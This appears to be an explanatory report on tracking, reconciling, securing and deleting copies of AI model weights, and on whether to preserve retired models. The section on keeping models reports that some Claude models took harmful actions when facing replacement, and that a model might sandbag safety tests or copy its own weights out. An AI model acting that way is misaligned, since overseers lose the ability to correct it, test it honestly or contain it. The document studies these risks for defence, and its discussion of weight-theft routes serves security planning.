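To link a compressed copy to its parent, a developer should record the parent's hash, the version and build settings of the program that compressed it, the processor type, the precision of each tensor and the hash of any calibration file. Liu and Tsai surveyed 198 popular repositories and found none that listed the compiler or processor type. A developer that makes its own compressed copies can log all of this automatically when it makes them, but would struggle to reconstruct it years later.

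### Rules for hard cases

There is no settled standard for the cases below, so a developer has to choose rules, write them down and apply them consistently.

A model split across many files counts as one copy if the files together are enough to run it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained on computers around the world. Each computer that generates training examples downloads the pieces of a checkpoint, assembles them, and checks the result's hash against a reference hash from the training machines. If half of a model's files are in Virginia and half in Ireland, the developer should register one copy and list both places.

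A registry should list a lower-precision version of the same weights as another copy under the existing entry, with its own format and hash. Rounding changes the numbers, but a separate entry would suggest that the developer had built another model. If the developer trains the rounded model further to recover lost quality, the result is a derivative and gets its own entry.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves when the two are loaded together. In the common low-rank design, the adapter stores the changes to an m × n block of weights as two thin blocks containing r(m + n) numbers in total, where r is small. For a 10,000 × 10,000 block and r = 16, that is 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million, or about 0.3 percent. The adapter can't run without its base, but the combination is a derivative and should have its own entry, which identifies the base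 by its hash. The entry should give the security rating of the combined model, because an adapter that removes the base model's refusals would otherwise look like a harmless small file.

An encrypted file counts as a copy for as long as any copy of its key exists, even if the key is stored elsewhere. Encrypting the same file twice normally produces two files with different hashes, so the developer should hash the weights before encryption and the encrypted file afterwards. An auditor without the key can use the second hash to confirm that the encrypted file has not changed, but has to trust the developer about its contents.

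Automatic snapshots could add too many lines to a registry. If each of the three sites takes a snapshot every night and keeps it for 30 days, recording every snapshot of the 636 copies separately would add 19,080 lines. One additional line is enough for each set of weights in a site's series of snapshots, if it gives the date when the last snapshot containing those weights expires. A snapshot sent to another site needs its own line.

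"Half-finished checkpoint" can mean two things. A complete save from the middle of training is a distinct set of weights and gets an entry. A save that failed partway through may be unusable, and the developer should mark it incomplete and delete it. But if enough tensors survive for somebody to repair the model, the save should count as a copy.

A model made by merging two parent models gets its own entry. In the simplest case, each of its weights is w = a·w₁ + (1 − a)·w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the parents' corresponding weights and a is between 0 and 1. The entry should list both parents and the value of a. Anyone who has the parents and knows a can recreate the merged model in minutes, so deleting only the merged file does not make the model unrecoverable. Until the developer tests the merged model, the developer should apply the stricter of the two parents' security rules to it.

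### What to record

The table shows a record for a hypothetical archived copy of the version that does not refuse requests. Some fields describe the weights and are the same for every copy, while others describe only this copy.

| Field | Describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Both | Model K-13, copy 2 |
| Parent model | Weights | K-04, with its hash |
| Hash | Copy | Hashes of the file manifest, the weights alone and the encrypted files |
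| Format | Copy | 16-bit, 200 files, encrypted |
| Location | Copy | Backup site, offline disk 31 |
| Custodian | Copy | A named employee and a deputy |
| Status | Copy | Archived |
| Safeguards present | Weights | Refusals trained out |
| Highest evaluated capability | Weights | Second-highest level on the company's cyber scale, tested June 2026 |
| Key holder | Copy | Two security staff, neither of them the custodian |
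| Date last checked | Copy | 3 September 2026, all files rehashed |
| Planned disposal | Copy | Delete on 1 March 2027 unless a court requires it |

If a model that serves customers disappears, someone will complain within minutes, but an archive could be missing for years without anyone noticing. Each entry therefore names a custodian who is responsible for checking the archive and gives the date of the last check. It should also record what the check involved, since confirming that a disk is on the shelf is much weaker evidence than rehashing its contents.

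The custodian and the key holder should be different people, so that neither can open the archive alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states, recommends two-person approval for operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. The key holder field also matters for preservation, because an encrypted archive becomes unreadable if the only person with the key leaves and nobody has a spare.

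"Safeguards present" should cover only safeguards in the weights, not filters around the running service. The developer also legitimately needs to be able to find its least restricted version. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice give their evaluation teams adequate access for testing, including access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations where appropriate.

A test result is useful only if it came from the exact weights in the archive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes hashing the weights inside a protected area of a chip during training, evaluation and deployment to confirm that the model is the same in all three, and estimates that this is one to four years from being feasible. A developer can already include the hash in its own test reports, but outsiders would have to trust the developer. The registry field should distinguish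 "untested" from "low", since most checkpoints never go through a full evaluation. Results need a date because better prompting or tools may later bring out abilities that the original testers missed.

The parent field is usually unverified. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that two common formats for recording a model's lineage, CycloneDX and SPDX, provide no cryptographic verification. A developer can support the stated parent by giving its hash and keeping the training log or conversion recipe.

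Recording each copy's status and planned disposal helps distinguish deliberate archives from leftovers. If an inactive copy has no disposal date and no stated reason for keeping it, the custodian should ask whether anyone still needs it.

The developer should compute hashes when it creates a copy, whether or not it plans to share the model. The UK government's voluntary *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI* (2025) asks developers to release hashes for model components they make available to others, according to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*. A shelved model that never leaves the company would not need a hash under that provision.

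### What a registry can leave out

Accountants call an item material if omitting it could change someone's decision. A registry without a materiality threshold could fill up with tiny experimental models. But thresholds based on size or computing power can exclude copies that matter.

An absolute threshold tends to miss early checkpoints. Suppose the run in the example used 5 × 10^25 operations, its 200 checkpoints were evenly spaced, and the registry covers only weights trained with more than 10^25. The first 40 checkpoints fall outside it, and with three copies of each, 120 of the 636 copies go unlisted. The earliest would be of little use to a thief, but checkpoint 40 contains a fifth of the training. That matters to an inspector worried that somebody might secretly continue the run, and a court order to delete everything trained on certain data could well cover it. A developer could also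 use the exemption to hide the finished model by labelling it "checkpoint 12". Hashing the exempt files as well would expose an exact copy of the finished model, but not a copy converted to another format.

An incremental threshold, which depends on how much a new version differs from one already on the list, can miss a version without safeguards. McKernon and colleagues suggest a full new entry when a version exceeds the best in its family by, for example, 20 percent in size, training compute or amount of data. Training a model not to refuse requests leaves its size unchanged and adds very little compute or data. They also propose a capability criterion, which might catch such a version, but acknowledge that reliable tests for it do not yet exist. Their registry would still omit a version that stays inside the company, because it requires registration only before public deployment.

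The EU sets an even higher bar for those who modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. That rule is meant to spare small firms the duties of a large developer, and it would be a poor guide to which weights are worth tracking. The legal article *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less compute materially changed a model's capabilities.

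The Code of Practice has a better test, although it serves another purpose. To treat a model as no riskier than an older one, a signatory needs more than benchmark scores. It must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference, including in safety mitigations, that could be expected to increase the risk materially. A version that does not refuse requests would probably fail the last condition even with identical benchmark scores. However, the test takes so much work that few developers will apply it to 200 checkpoints.

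A developer can avoid most of that problem by listing every copy and applying the threshold only to how much staff write about it. Software can fill in the hash, format, location and date for all 636 copies. Staff then write 13 descriptions, one for each variant and one shared by the 200 checkpoints, covering their custodian, safeguards and disposal date. Untested checkpoints should take the security rating of the finished model until testing shows that a lower one is justified. The testing should include a modest amount of further training, perhaps 1 percent of the original compute, since a thief could also train the checkpoint further. Any version with fewer safeguards than the released model should get its own full description, regardless of file size.

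## Checking the registry against what is in storage

Software can add a copy to the registry automatically only if someone makes the copy with a tool that reports to the registry. An engineer who uses an ordinary copy command may leave no entry, and so may a storage system that takes snapshots on its own schedule. To find these copies, the developer has to search its storage and compare the results with the registry, which accountants call reconciliation. The steps work best in this order:

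1. Restrict weights to a small set of approved storage systems.
2. Log every creation, copy, transfer and deletion.
3. Scan all storage, approved or not, for files that contain weights.
4. Match each copy found to a line in the registry.
5. Investigate every copy without a line and every line without a copy.
6. Have someone who does not run the registry repeat a random sample of the work.

The first step, limiting where weights may be stored, reduces the work in the others. Suppose the developer has 10,000 volumes (a volume is a unit of storage that a computer treats as one disk) and allows weights on only 200 of them. Most of the detailed matching then involves those 200, and a weight file on any other volume breaks the rules even if it has a registry entry.

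### Keeping weights in few places

RAND's 2024 report on weight theft defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Even at SL2, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professionals, RAND considers it critical to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems with access controls, because many other protections depend on this.

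Stealing a model from an additional, less secure copy is one of the 38 attack routes in the report. An attacker who finds a neglected backup can bypass the defences around the main copy. The security team may not know that a researcher's local copy or a leftover checkpoint exists, or may protect it badly. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo lists the same route and asks US agencies to help developers control access to every system that stores weights.

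RAND's examples come from outside AI. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data on 17.5 million veterans and service members on a laptop that was stolen. Attackers got into Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment. In 2017 an employee of London's Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street with confidential security plans on it. A 4-bit copy of a one-trillion-parameter model is about 0.5 TB, so it would also fit on a portable drive. These cases don't show how often AI developers lose track of weights.

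RAND's rules on copying model weights become stricter at higher security levels (SLs). At SL2, weights may be stored on servers but never on laptops. Untracked copies may still exist inside the company's network, so the developer must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly. At SL3, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, weights stay in a few centrally managed locations. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. An unlisted copy may therefore be a bookkeeping problem at SL2, but at SL3 it means a control has failed. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows would not meet the SL3 rules, including workflows that use popular debugging software that gives users full access to the weights.

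The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Every system that reads these weights directly must be inside an enclave and may run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to another enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Enclaves give an auditor a well-defined place to search, but each physical transfer also puts a copy on media that a network scan can't reach.

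### Gaps for backups and checkpoints

A developer could follow this guidance and still lack rules for most of its inactive copies. A newer list of controls from RAND includes regular backups of model weights, but its inventory control covers only "production" models. That wording leaves out checkpoints, rejected candidates, shelved models and any version the safety team trained not to refuse requests. Retired models would probably drop off the inventory too.

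In the earlier example, at most 12 of the developer's 456 copies contain the released model: ten serving copies, the stored original and its backup. A production inventory could omit the other 444, of which 222 are backups. RAND's controls on encryption, hashing and server storage apply to weights in general, so an unlisted checkpoint should still get protection, but without an entry nobody would know to check that it did.

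None of the 43 controls in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues specifically covers backups, checkpoints or an inventory of copies, although one requires an inventory of suppliers. Later versions may fill this gap, since the first covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips, and later ones will add controls from existing government standards. Each developer also decides which of its models need SL5 protection, so an early checkpoint might be kept outside the enclaves.

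The limit on outgoing data makes backups at a second site laborious. A 30 TB disk holds two resumable checkpoints of 14 TB each, so backing up 200 checkpoints would take 100 disks. Each disk needs its own entries in the registry until somebody wipes or destroys it.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project behind the SL5 standard wants US developers to be able to activate it within three to six months of deciding to. A developer would have to spend part of that time finding model copies made under looser rules, and could not secure or delete any it missed. It should therefore start a complete inventory years before activation, as it would with the buildings.

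RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, with devices that let data pass in only one direction. A finished model in such a facility should be easy to count, but its checkpoints and backups could remain in ordinary storage.

### Logging copies and scanning for them

RAND wants developers at SL2 and above to record all direct access to weights in a log that nobody can edit. To help reconcile the registry with storage, each entry should give the time, the account, the hash of the weights, the source and destination, and whether the event created or deleted a copy. The storage software should write these entries itself, because people forget to. It should also log when snapshots expire. Moving a copy to another volume is a creation followed by a deletion, and if the deletion fails, the developer has two copies where it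 expects one.

A scanner should identify files by their contents rather than their names. Files in two common formats for weights, safetensors and GGUF, begin with a description of the tensors (blocks of weights) they contain, so the scanner can recognise them by reading only a small part of each. The number and shapes of the tensors also suggest which model a file came from. This helps identify lower-precision copies, whose hashes match nothing in the registry. The scanner has to unpack compressed archives before it can read these descriptions.

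Well-encrypted weights look like random data. Unless the registry has a hash of the encrypted file, the scanner can only flag large, random-looking files, and somebody has to ask their owners what they contain.

A scanner reading 10 gigabytes per second would need about six and a half days to read the 5.7 PB in the earlier example. A developer could instead check file descriptions every night and rehash the full contents in rotation over three months, which requires reading less than 1 gigabyte per second.

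Staff and software keep making and deleting copies during a scan, so the developer should choose a cut-off time and use the log to correct for later events. Otherwise, a copy made at noon on a volume that the scanner reaches at three o'clock would look unlisted.

### Balancing the count

Nuclear regulators have long experience of comparing records with stocks. Countries with safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty must maintain their own accounting systems for nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains. The IAEA is the UN-linked agency that inspects them. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear plants in the United States, uses this calculation:

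inventory difference = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory.

The part in brackets is what the records predict, and the ending inventory is what staff physically find. A US Department of Energy glossary lists the same calculation as "material unaccounted for". Plants that process material in bulk, such as powders and liquids, expect a nonzero difference because their measurements are imprecise. A facility that holds only separate items should get exactly zero. The NRC treats any other result there as a serious problem, because it means either that an item is lost, diverted or misplaced, or that the bookkeeping is inadequate.

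Model copies are separate items, so their difference should also be zero. The expected number is

opening copies + created + received − deleted.

A developer that starts the month with 240 copies, creates 60, receives 5 from outside and deletes 90 should have 240 + 60 + 5 − 90 = 215. If the scan finds 218, the developer has at least three copies to explain. The NRC subtracts the physical count from the records, so its formula gives a difference of −3. A nuclear inspector worries most about a positive difference, which means material is missing, but an auditor looking for unlisted weights worries more about a negative one.

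It helps to do the calculation separately for each site, much as nuclear accountants divide facilities into "material balance areas". A copy sent from one site to another counts as created at the receiving site. Here is one way the 218 copies could be distributed.

| | Training site | Backup site | Serving site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening copies | 120 | 90 | 30 | 240 |
| Created | 40 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
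| Received from outside | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Deleted | 60 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Expected | 100 | 90 | 25 | 215 |
| Found | 104 | 88 | 26 | 218 |
| Found minus expected | +4 | −2 | +1 | +3 |

In total, there are three more copies in storage than in the registry, but comparing the counts site by site shows at least five surplus copies and two missing ones. Errors could also cancel out within a site. If an engineer at the serving site deleted a listed copy without logging it and left an unlisted copy of another model, that site's total would still be right. The developer therefore has to match each copy to a registry line by hash and location, and use the totals only as a quick check.

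Staff should find out why a copy is missing or surplus before they correct the registry. A missing copy may be on a disk that was disconnected during the scan, or somebody may have deleted it without logging the deletion. A surplus copy may come from a failed deletion or an unlogged debugging session. If staff just add surplus copies to the registry, next month's count will match but the cause will remain. Before deleting a surplus copy, they should also record the file's owner and timestamps, which are often the best evidence of how it got there.

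The opening count can also be wrong. If the first scan and later scans all miss an archive, it will be absent from both sides of the calculation and the result will always be zero. The developer should compare its list of volumes with purchase records and cloud bills to check that the scan covers all the storage it owns or rents.

### Copies that leave without changing the count

A developer that sends a copy of its weights to a partner still has as many copies as before, whereas a plant that ships out uranium has less left. The formula for copies therefore subtracts deletions but not copies sent. If the developer in the example sends a copy to a partner, its own expected count stays at 215 and the partner's count rises by one. The developer needs a separate ledger that lists the recipient, date and agreed deletion date for each copy sent.

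The nuclear comparison fails for theft. A stolen fuel rod leaves the physical count short of the records, whereas if somebody takes an unlogged copy of a model out of the building, the developer still expects 215 copies and finds 215. Reconciliation can find copies left inside the storage it covers, but a matching count is no evidence that nobody has stolen the weights.

One partial substitute is to match each read of the weights to a known purpose. Suppose the storage log shows 14 complete reads of an archived model in a month, and the developer can attribute 13 of them to backups, hash checks and approved tests. The developer should then find out who made the fourteenth and where the data went. Thiergart and colleagues recommend similar accounting for data leaving an enclave. Neither method is complete. For example, a server running the model already has the weights in memory, so an attacker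 who controls it can copy them without another read from storage.

Limits on outgoing data slow a theft even if no one notices it. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights as long as total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At 400 kilobytes per hour, RAND's example of such a limit, about 3.5 gigabytes could leave in a year, and extracting a 0.5 TB copy would take more than 140 years.

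RAND also suggests a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte per approved researcher and, as an example, a maximum of 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could extract the same 0.5 TB in ten months. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its full size, and on that assumption the theft would take one month. Individual quotas therefore need to be combined with a total limit much lower than 50 gigabytes a month. Some experts RAND interviewed considered such limits very effective and easy to work with, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

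### How many volumes to inspect

Software can scan every online volume. Sampling is useful for the independent check in step 6 and for offline disks that somebody has to fetch and connect.

Suppose there are N volumes, and k of them each hold one unlisted copy. An inspector who chooses n volumes at random has a chance of n/N of including any particular volume, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of missing the copy on it. The inspector misses all k copies with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

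P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k.

The exact probability is slightly higher, because an inspector doesn't choose the same volume twice. To find the sample needed for a given P, rearrange the formula:

n ≈ N × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)).

The table gives results for 10,000 volumes.

| Unlisted copies, on separate volumes | Chance that 150 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
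| 1 | 1.5% | 9,500 |
| 5 | 7% | About 4,500 |
| 20 | 26% | About 1,400 |
| 100 | 78% | About 300 |

Sampling is good at detecting a widespread habit, such as engineers leaving checkpoints in personal folders, but it is nearly useless for finding a single stray copy. If 150 inspections find nothing, the inspector can be 95 percent confident only that there are fewer than about 200 unlisted copies on separate volumes.

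These figures hold only if the copies are spread out and nobody has placed them to avoid inspection. If all 20 are on one volume, 1,400 inspections have only a 14 percent chance of finding them. The scanner must also recognise every weight file it reads. If it identifies only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of 20 scattered copies in 1,400 inspections falls from 95 to about 77 percent.

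The inspector can measure the scanner's success rate by planting harmless dummy files. These should imitate the formats the developer uses, including compressed archives and 4-bit versions, and the team running the scan should not know where they are. If the scan finds 18 of 20, it probably misses some real files too, and the two it missed may show which format it has trouble detecting.

The inspector should choose the sample and keep it secret until the inspection starts. Looking for the copy listed on a registry line tests whether that copy exists, but an inspector could check every line this way without finding one unlisted copy. To test whether the registry is complete, the inspector should also start from a storage volume and look up everything on it in the registry.

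### Common failures and their signs

Most unlisted copies probably come from routine work, and many leave some sign outside the registry.

| Failure | How it happens | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten snapshot | Someone deletes a model, but an earlier snapshot retains it | Used space does not fall after the deletion, or exceeds the total size of the visible files |
| Departed owner | An engineer leaves the company or changes teams | The custodian or file owner is no longer in the staff directory |
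| Leftover cache | A server stops running a model but keeps the local copy | The server is idle, but its disk is nearly full |
| Unlogged conversion | Someone makes a 4-bit version for a quick test | The file's tensor shapes match a registered model, but its hash is unknown |
| Offline media | Someone exports a copy to a disk and puts it on a shelf | The log shows an export to a device that no scan has seen since |
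| Partner system | An outside company keeps a copy after a project ends | The ledger shows a copy sent but no confirmation of deletion |

Copies whose owners have left are the easiest to deal with. The developer can compare the registry with the staff directory every night and require that a new custodian be named before an engineer's last day. Snapshots take more work because they may not appear in ordinary file searches, so the scanner needs a list from the storage system itself.

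Offline disks need a physical count. Each should have a serial number, a numbered seal and a record of everyone who has held it, and the inspector should open a random sample to confirm the contents match their hashes. A disk remains in the count after it fails or the developer takes it out of service, because someone might still recover weights from it. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* call for developers to track the custody of decommissioned hardware and destroy it. A disk that has left storage without a destruction record should therefore count as a missing copy, even if staff are sure someone shredded it.

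The developer usually can't scan a partner's storage, but it can compare its ledger with contracts, invoices and the partner's own list of copies. It can also ask the partner about any copy whose agreed deletion date passes without confirmation. A partner that still offers the model to users after that date must have access to a running copy. If the partner has only archived its copy, the partner's answer may be the only evidence the developer has.

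## Keeping or deleting a retired model

Once a developer has reconciled its registry, it can decide which sets of weights to keep and how many copies of each. It can keep a model and still delete most copies of it. In the earlier example, 12 of the developer's 456 copies contain the released model. On the day it withdraws the product, the developer could delete the ten serving copies and keep the original and a backup at another site.

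There are several reasons to keep a retired model. Researchers can compare it with newer ones or rerun old tests with better methods. The company may want to bring it back. *On model weight preservation*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, recounts how OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in August 2025 after a public outcry. Somebody investigating an accident needs the exact weights involved, because a later version may behave differently. Saved checkpoints can also be evidence of how a developer trained a model. Some people also think a model might have interests of its own.

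Developers also have reasons to delete a retired model. A thief or a dishonest employee can take any copy that still exists, and a regulator may order deletion if the developer trained the model on unlawfully collected data. Storage costs money too, though most of that cost comes from checkpoints.

A developer that deletes every copy of a model can't get it back, and retraining is unlikely to produce exactly the same weights. When in doubt, it makes sense to keep the model, since it can still be deleted later. This holds only if the archive is secure, because a theft can't be undone either.

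### What Anthropic has promised to keep

Anthropic has made the clearest public promise to keep retired models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. It sets no start date for released models, so the promise seems to cover those that Anthropic had already retired. The words "moving forward" suggest that it covers only internal models deployed after the announcement.

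Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping retired models. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and the company hopes that models will find retirement less concerning if it doesn't mean deletion. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences.

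The constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from the model, makes an exception to the company's promise to preserve model weights for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. It also says that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist, but does not name a successor or a method. If another organisation took custody, somebody would have to protect and register its copy. Without such an arrangement, whoever buys a bankrupt company's assets could also get its model weights.

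In its promise, Anthropic does not mention intermediate checkpoints, rejected candidates, or shelved models that never had significant internal use, and it does not define "significant". If the developer with 456 copies made the same promise, it would have to keep only one of its 222 sets of weights, unless its staff used others heavily. One copy of each set it had to keep would be enough. Anthropic also does not say whether a 4-bit version would count, and it provides for no outside check that the weights still exist.

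A model may stop running even if its weights are kept, because chips and software libraries change. One that nobody has loaded for five years may need weeks of engineering to work again. An archive should include the architecture, the tokenizer and the software that served the model, and somebody should load the model from time to time to check that it still gives the same answers.

The developer needs to decide separately what to do with checkpoints, and can base that decision partly on cost. Its 200 resumable checkpoints, with backups, take up 5.6 PB. If it kept only the 16-bit weights of every tenth checkpoint, the archive would shrink to 80 TB, about 1.4 percent of its current size. Researchers could still study the model's development, but the reduced checkpoints would be weaker evidence of how the developer trained it.

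No other large developer seems to have published a comparable promise. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o without committing to keep weights. If a developer publishes a model's weights, somebody will probably preserve them, but the developer can no longer delete the model or control its use.

### A retired model that still runs

Storing a model's weights costs far less than keeping the model in service. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, because each one uses chips and engineers' time. Most retired models therefore go offline.

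Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, unusually, left it available to paying users. Opus 3 was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, which includes an interview about the model's development, use and preferences. Anthropic keeps a record of the interview with the weights but doesn't promise to act on the preferences. Keeping Opus 3 available was one of two more speculative ideas that Anthropic acted on. The other was a newsletter, which it set up after the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings". Anthropic planned for Opus 3 to write weekly essays for at least three months, which staff would review and post by hand.

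Opus 3 was therefore still producing new text for the public after its retirement. Its weights have to be on working servers, which leaves them exposed. A registry that marked every copy "archived" on 5 January would have been wrong. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

### Whether to keep a dangerous model

Häggström thinks Anthropic should not have made its promise. He imagines that a Claude model has been on the market for some time when somebody discovers that it is extremely dangerous, for example because it can help build biological weapons. He finds this plausible because people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, and because a capable model might deliberately do badly on safety tests. Anthropic would then have to shut the model down quickly, and keeping the weights could be reckless because an outsider might steal them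 or an AI system might copy them out.

Destroying the archived copy of a retired model prevents anyone from stealing it later, although the company or a competitor could still train a similar model. If somebody has already stolen a copy, destroying the archive doesn't remove the danger, and the company loses its best means of studying what the thief has.

*Model weight preservation*, a Meditations on Digital Minds blog post on the ethics of AI welfare, calls Häggström's concern fairly compelling. Its author considers the reply that an unconditional promise would make deals with misaligned AI systems easier, but doubts that anyone would believe such a promise. A promise with safety exceptions would be more credible. Anthropic's promise partly fits this description because it makes an exception for extreme cases, but the only example it gives is a legal duty, so it is unclear whether the company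 would delete a model just because it was dangerous.

A reader commenting on Häggström's post suggests keeping the dangerous model in a maximum-security facility with no network connection, where safety researchers could study it until a fixed date for permanent deletion. This looks like the best compromise if the developer can reduce its holdings to one or two offline copies. Deletion on that date should be the default, and any extension should require approval from a small group of named people. The developer should also encrypt the copies so that it can make them unreadable within minutes if the facility's security fails.

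Häggström also rejects preserving weights to discourage models from resisting shutdown. In his view, if a company has to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI system, it should not have developed and deployed that system. Meditations on Digital Minds is more favourable to the policy as a precedent, because it could help establish a cooperative relationship with future AI systems and a habit of avoiding irreversible actions.

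### Whether preservation helps the model

The same post expresses much more doubt that storing weights would directly benefit a model, even if models have interests, because it is unclear who would survive. If a model is a mathematical object, like the number 2, nobody can destroy it, so it doesn't need preserving. If it exists only as long as some physical copy does, an archive preserves the model, but perhaps not the being that could be harmed or helped.

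The author compares weights to DNA. If someone used your stored DNA after your death to create a person with the same genes, you would not survive as that person. One objection is that weights encode a model's psychology, whereas DNA does not encode a human's. The author replies that if someone in a distant galaxy had both your DNA and your psychology, that person's survival would still not be yours.

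The being with interests might instead be the model as it runs on particular chips, or a single conversation that moves between chips. Saving the weights would probably preserve neither. Estimates in the post suggest that preserving all the hardware would cost a million to 100 million times as much as storing one copy of the weights, but they came from three chatbots and are weak evidence.

On another theory, a copy continues what matters in the survival of the copy it was made from. Preserving any one copy might then help, but the author thinks preserving the original hardware copy, from which all the others descend, would be better. Two copies with the same hash are interchangeable for security or research, but a developer that took this theory seriously would also need its registry to record which disk held the original and which copies came from it.

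The author also suggests asking models about this in their retirement interviews. In conversations with the author, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported that they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. The author is not confident that such answers bring anyone closer to the truth, but sees some moral reason to listen to them.

These doubts weaken the welfare case for an archive but not the research case. Because two extra copies cost little, even a small chance of benefiting the model may justify keeping them, unless the model is dangerous or a regulator has ordered its deletion.

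### Deleting every copy

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index, and the data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. Even a thorough erasure of one disk leaves other copies untouched. A developer that wants to get rid of a model should work in this order:

1. Stop backups, snapshots and deployment software from making new copies.
2. List every copy of the weights, including those that partners hold, and every derivative that has to go too.
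3. Set aside anything the law requires the developer to keep, and record the reason.
4. Make sure that the registry has the hashes of everything on the list.
5. Erase or destroy the storage media, or destroy the keys to encrypted copies.
6. Scan all storage again after the last snapshot has expired, and get written confirmation from partners.
7. Keep the registry entries and hashes, marked "deleted", with the date, the method and the names of the people who did it.

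After deleting a model, the developer still needs a record of its hashes because a scanner can't recognise a surviving copy without them. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the weights. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice can also use this record to support a claim that its security duty has ended.

Step 5 depends on whom the developer wants to defeat. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Their guide, which the US standards agency NIST published in September 2025, replaces an edition from 2014. A summary by Cyber Compliance Watch describes its three methods:

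| Method | What it involves | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting the storage that users can reach | Stops casual retrieval |
| Purge | Advanced techniques, such as erasing whole blocks or destroying encryption keys | Stops sophisticated laboratory attacks |
| Destroy | Shredding or burning the media | Makes the data unrecoverable |

A company worried about foreign intelligence services should not rely on clearing, which means overwriting the data. Solid-state drives spread data over spare cells that users can't reach, so an overwrite may land elsewhere and leave the old weights in place. Overwriting is also slow, taking about 33 hours for a 30 TB disk at 250 megabytes per second. Shredding is faster, but it destroys everything else on the disk.

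A developer that rents storage can't shred the disks or even find out which ones held its files, so it depends on the cloud provider's procedures. NIST says the new edition covers how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation of the clear and purge methods. The edition also emphasises an organisation-wide programme over decisions about each disk. This suits model weights, because copies are often in so many places that a careful decision about one disk achieves little.

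### Destroying the only key

A developer that encrypts a model's weights can later make them unreadable by destroying the key, a method called cryptographic erase. The encrypted file stays where it is. A common type of key has 256 bits, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take more than 10^51 years. Destroying one key can therefore make petabytes of data unreadable at once, including snapshots and offline disks that would take weeks to collect.

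The method works only under these conditions:

- The developer encrypted the weights before writing them to storage. If it stored a plain copy first and encrypted it later, parts of the plain copy may remain on the disk.
- No decrypted copy survives anywhere, for example in a server's memory, a cache or a partner's data centre.
- The developer has destroyed every copy of the key, including backups of the key store and any fragments that several custodians could combine.
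- Nobody can recreate the key, for example by guessing a password from which the software derived it.
- The encryption has no flaw that an attacker could exploit for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Somebody who copied the encrypted file years ago can keep it and wait.

Many systems use a master key to encrypt the keys for individual files. Destroying the master key makes all those files unreadable, except any whose individual key someone has saved unencrypted. A developer should therefore give each set of weights its own master key, so that it can delete one model without losing other files.

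An archive of an encrypted model needs at least one spare key, but cryptographic erase, which deletes a model by destroying its keys, fails if a spare is forgotten. The developer therefore has to track keys as carefully as it tracks copies.

An auditor can't inspect a deleted key, so the best available evidence of its deletion comes from a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs encryption internally. If the module's settings always prevented anyone from exporting the key, and its log records the deletion, the auditor has good reason to believe that the key is gone. If staff could export the key, the log is only weak evidence that no copy remains.

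### What US regulators accepted as proof

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to delete models. *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, an article by the law firm Mintz, traces this remedy to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected data from Facebook users. In a later case, *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) argued that the FTC should deprive wrongdoers of technology they build from unlawfully collected images.

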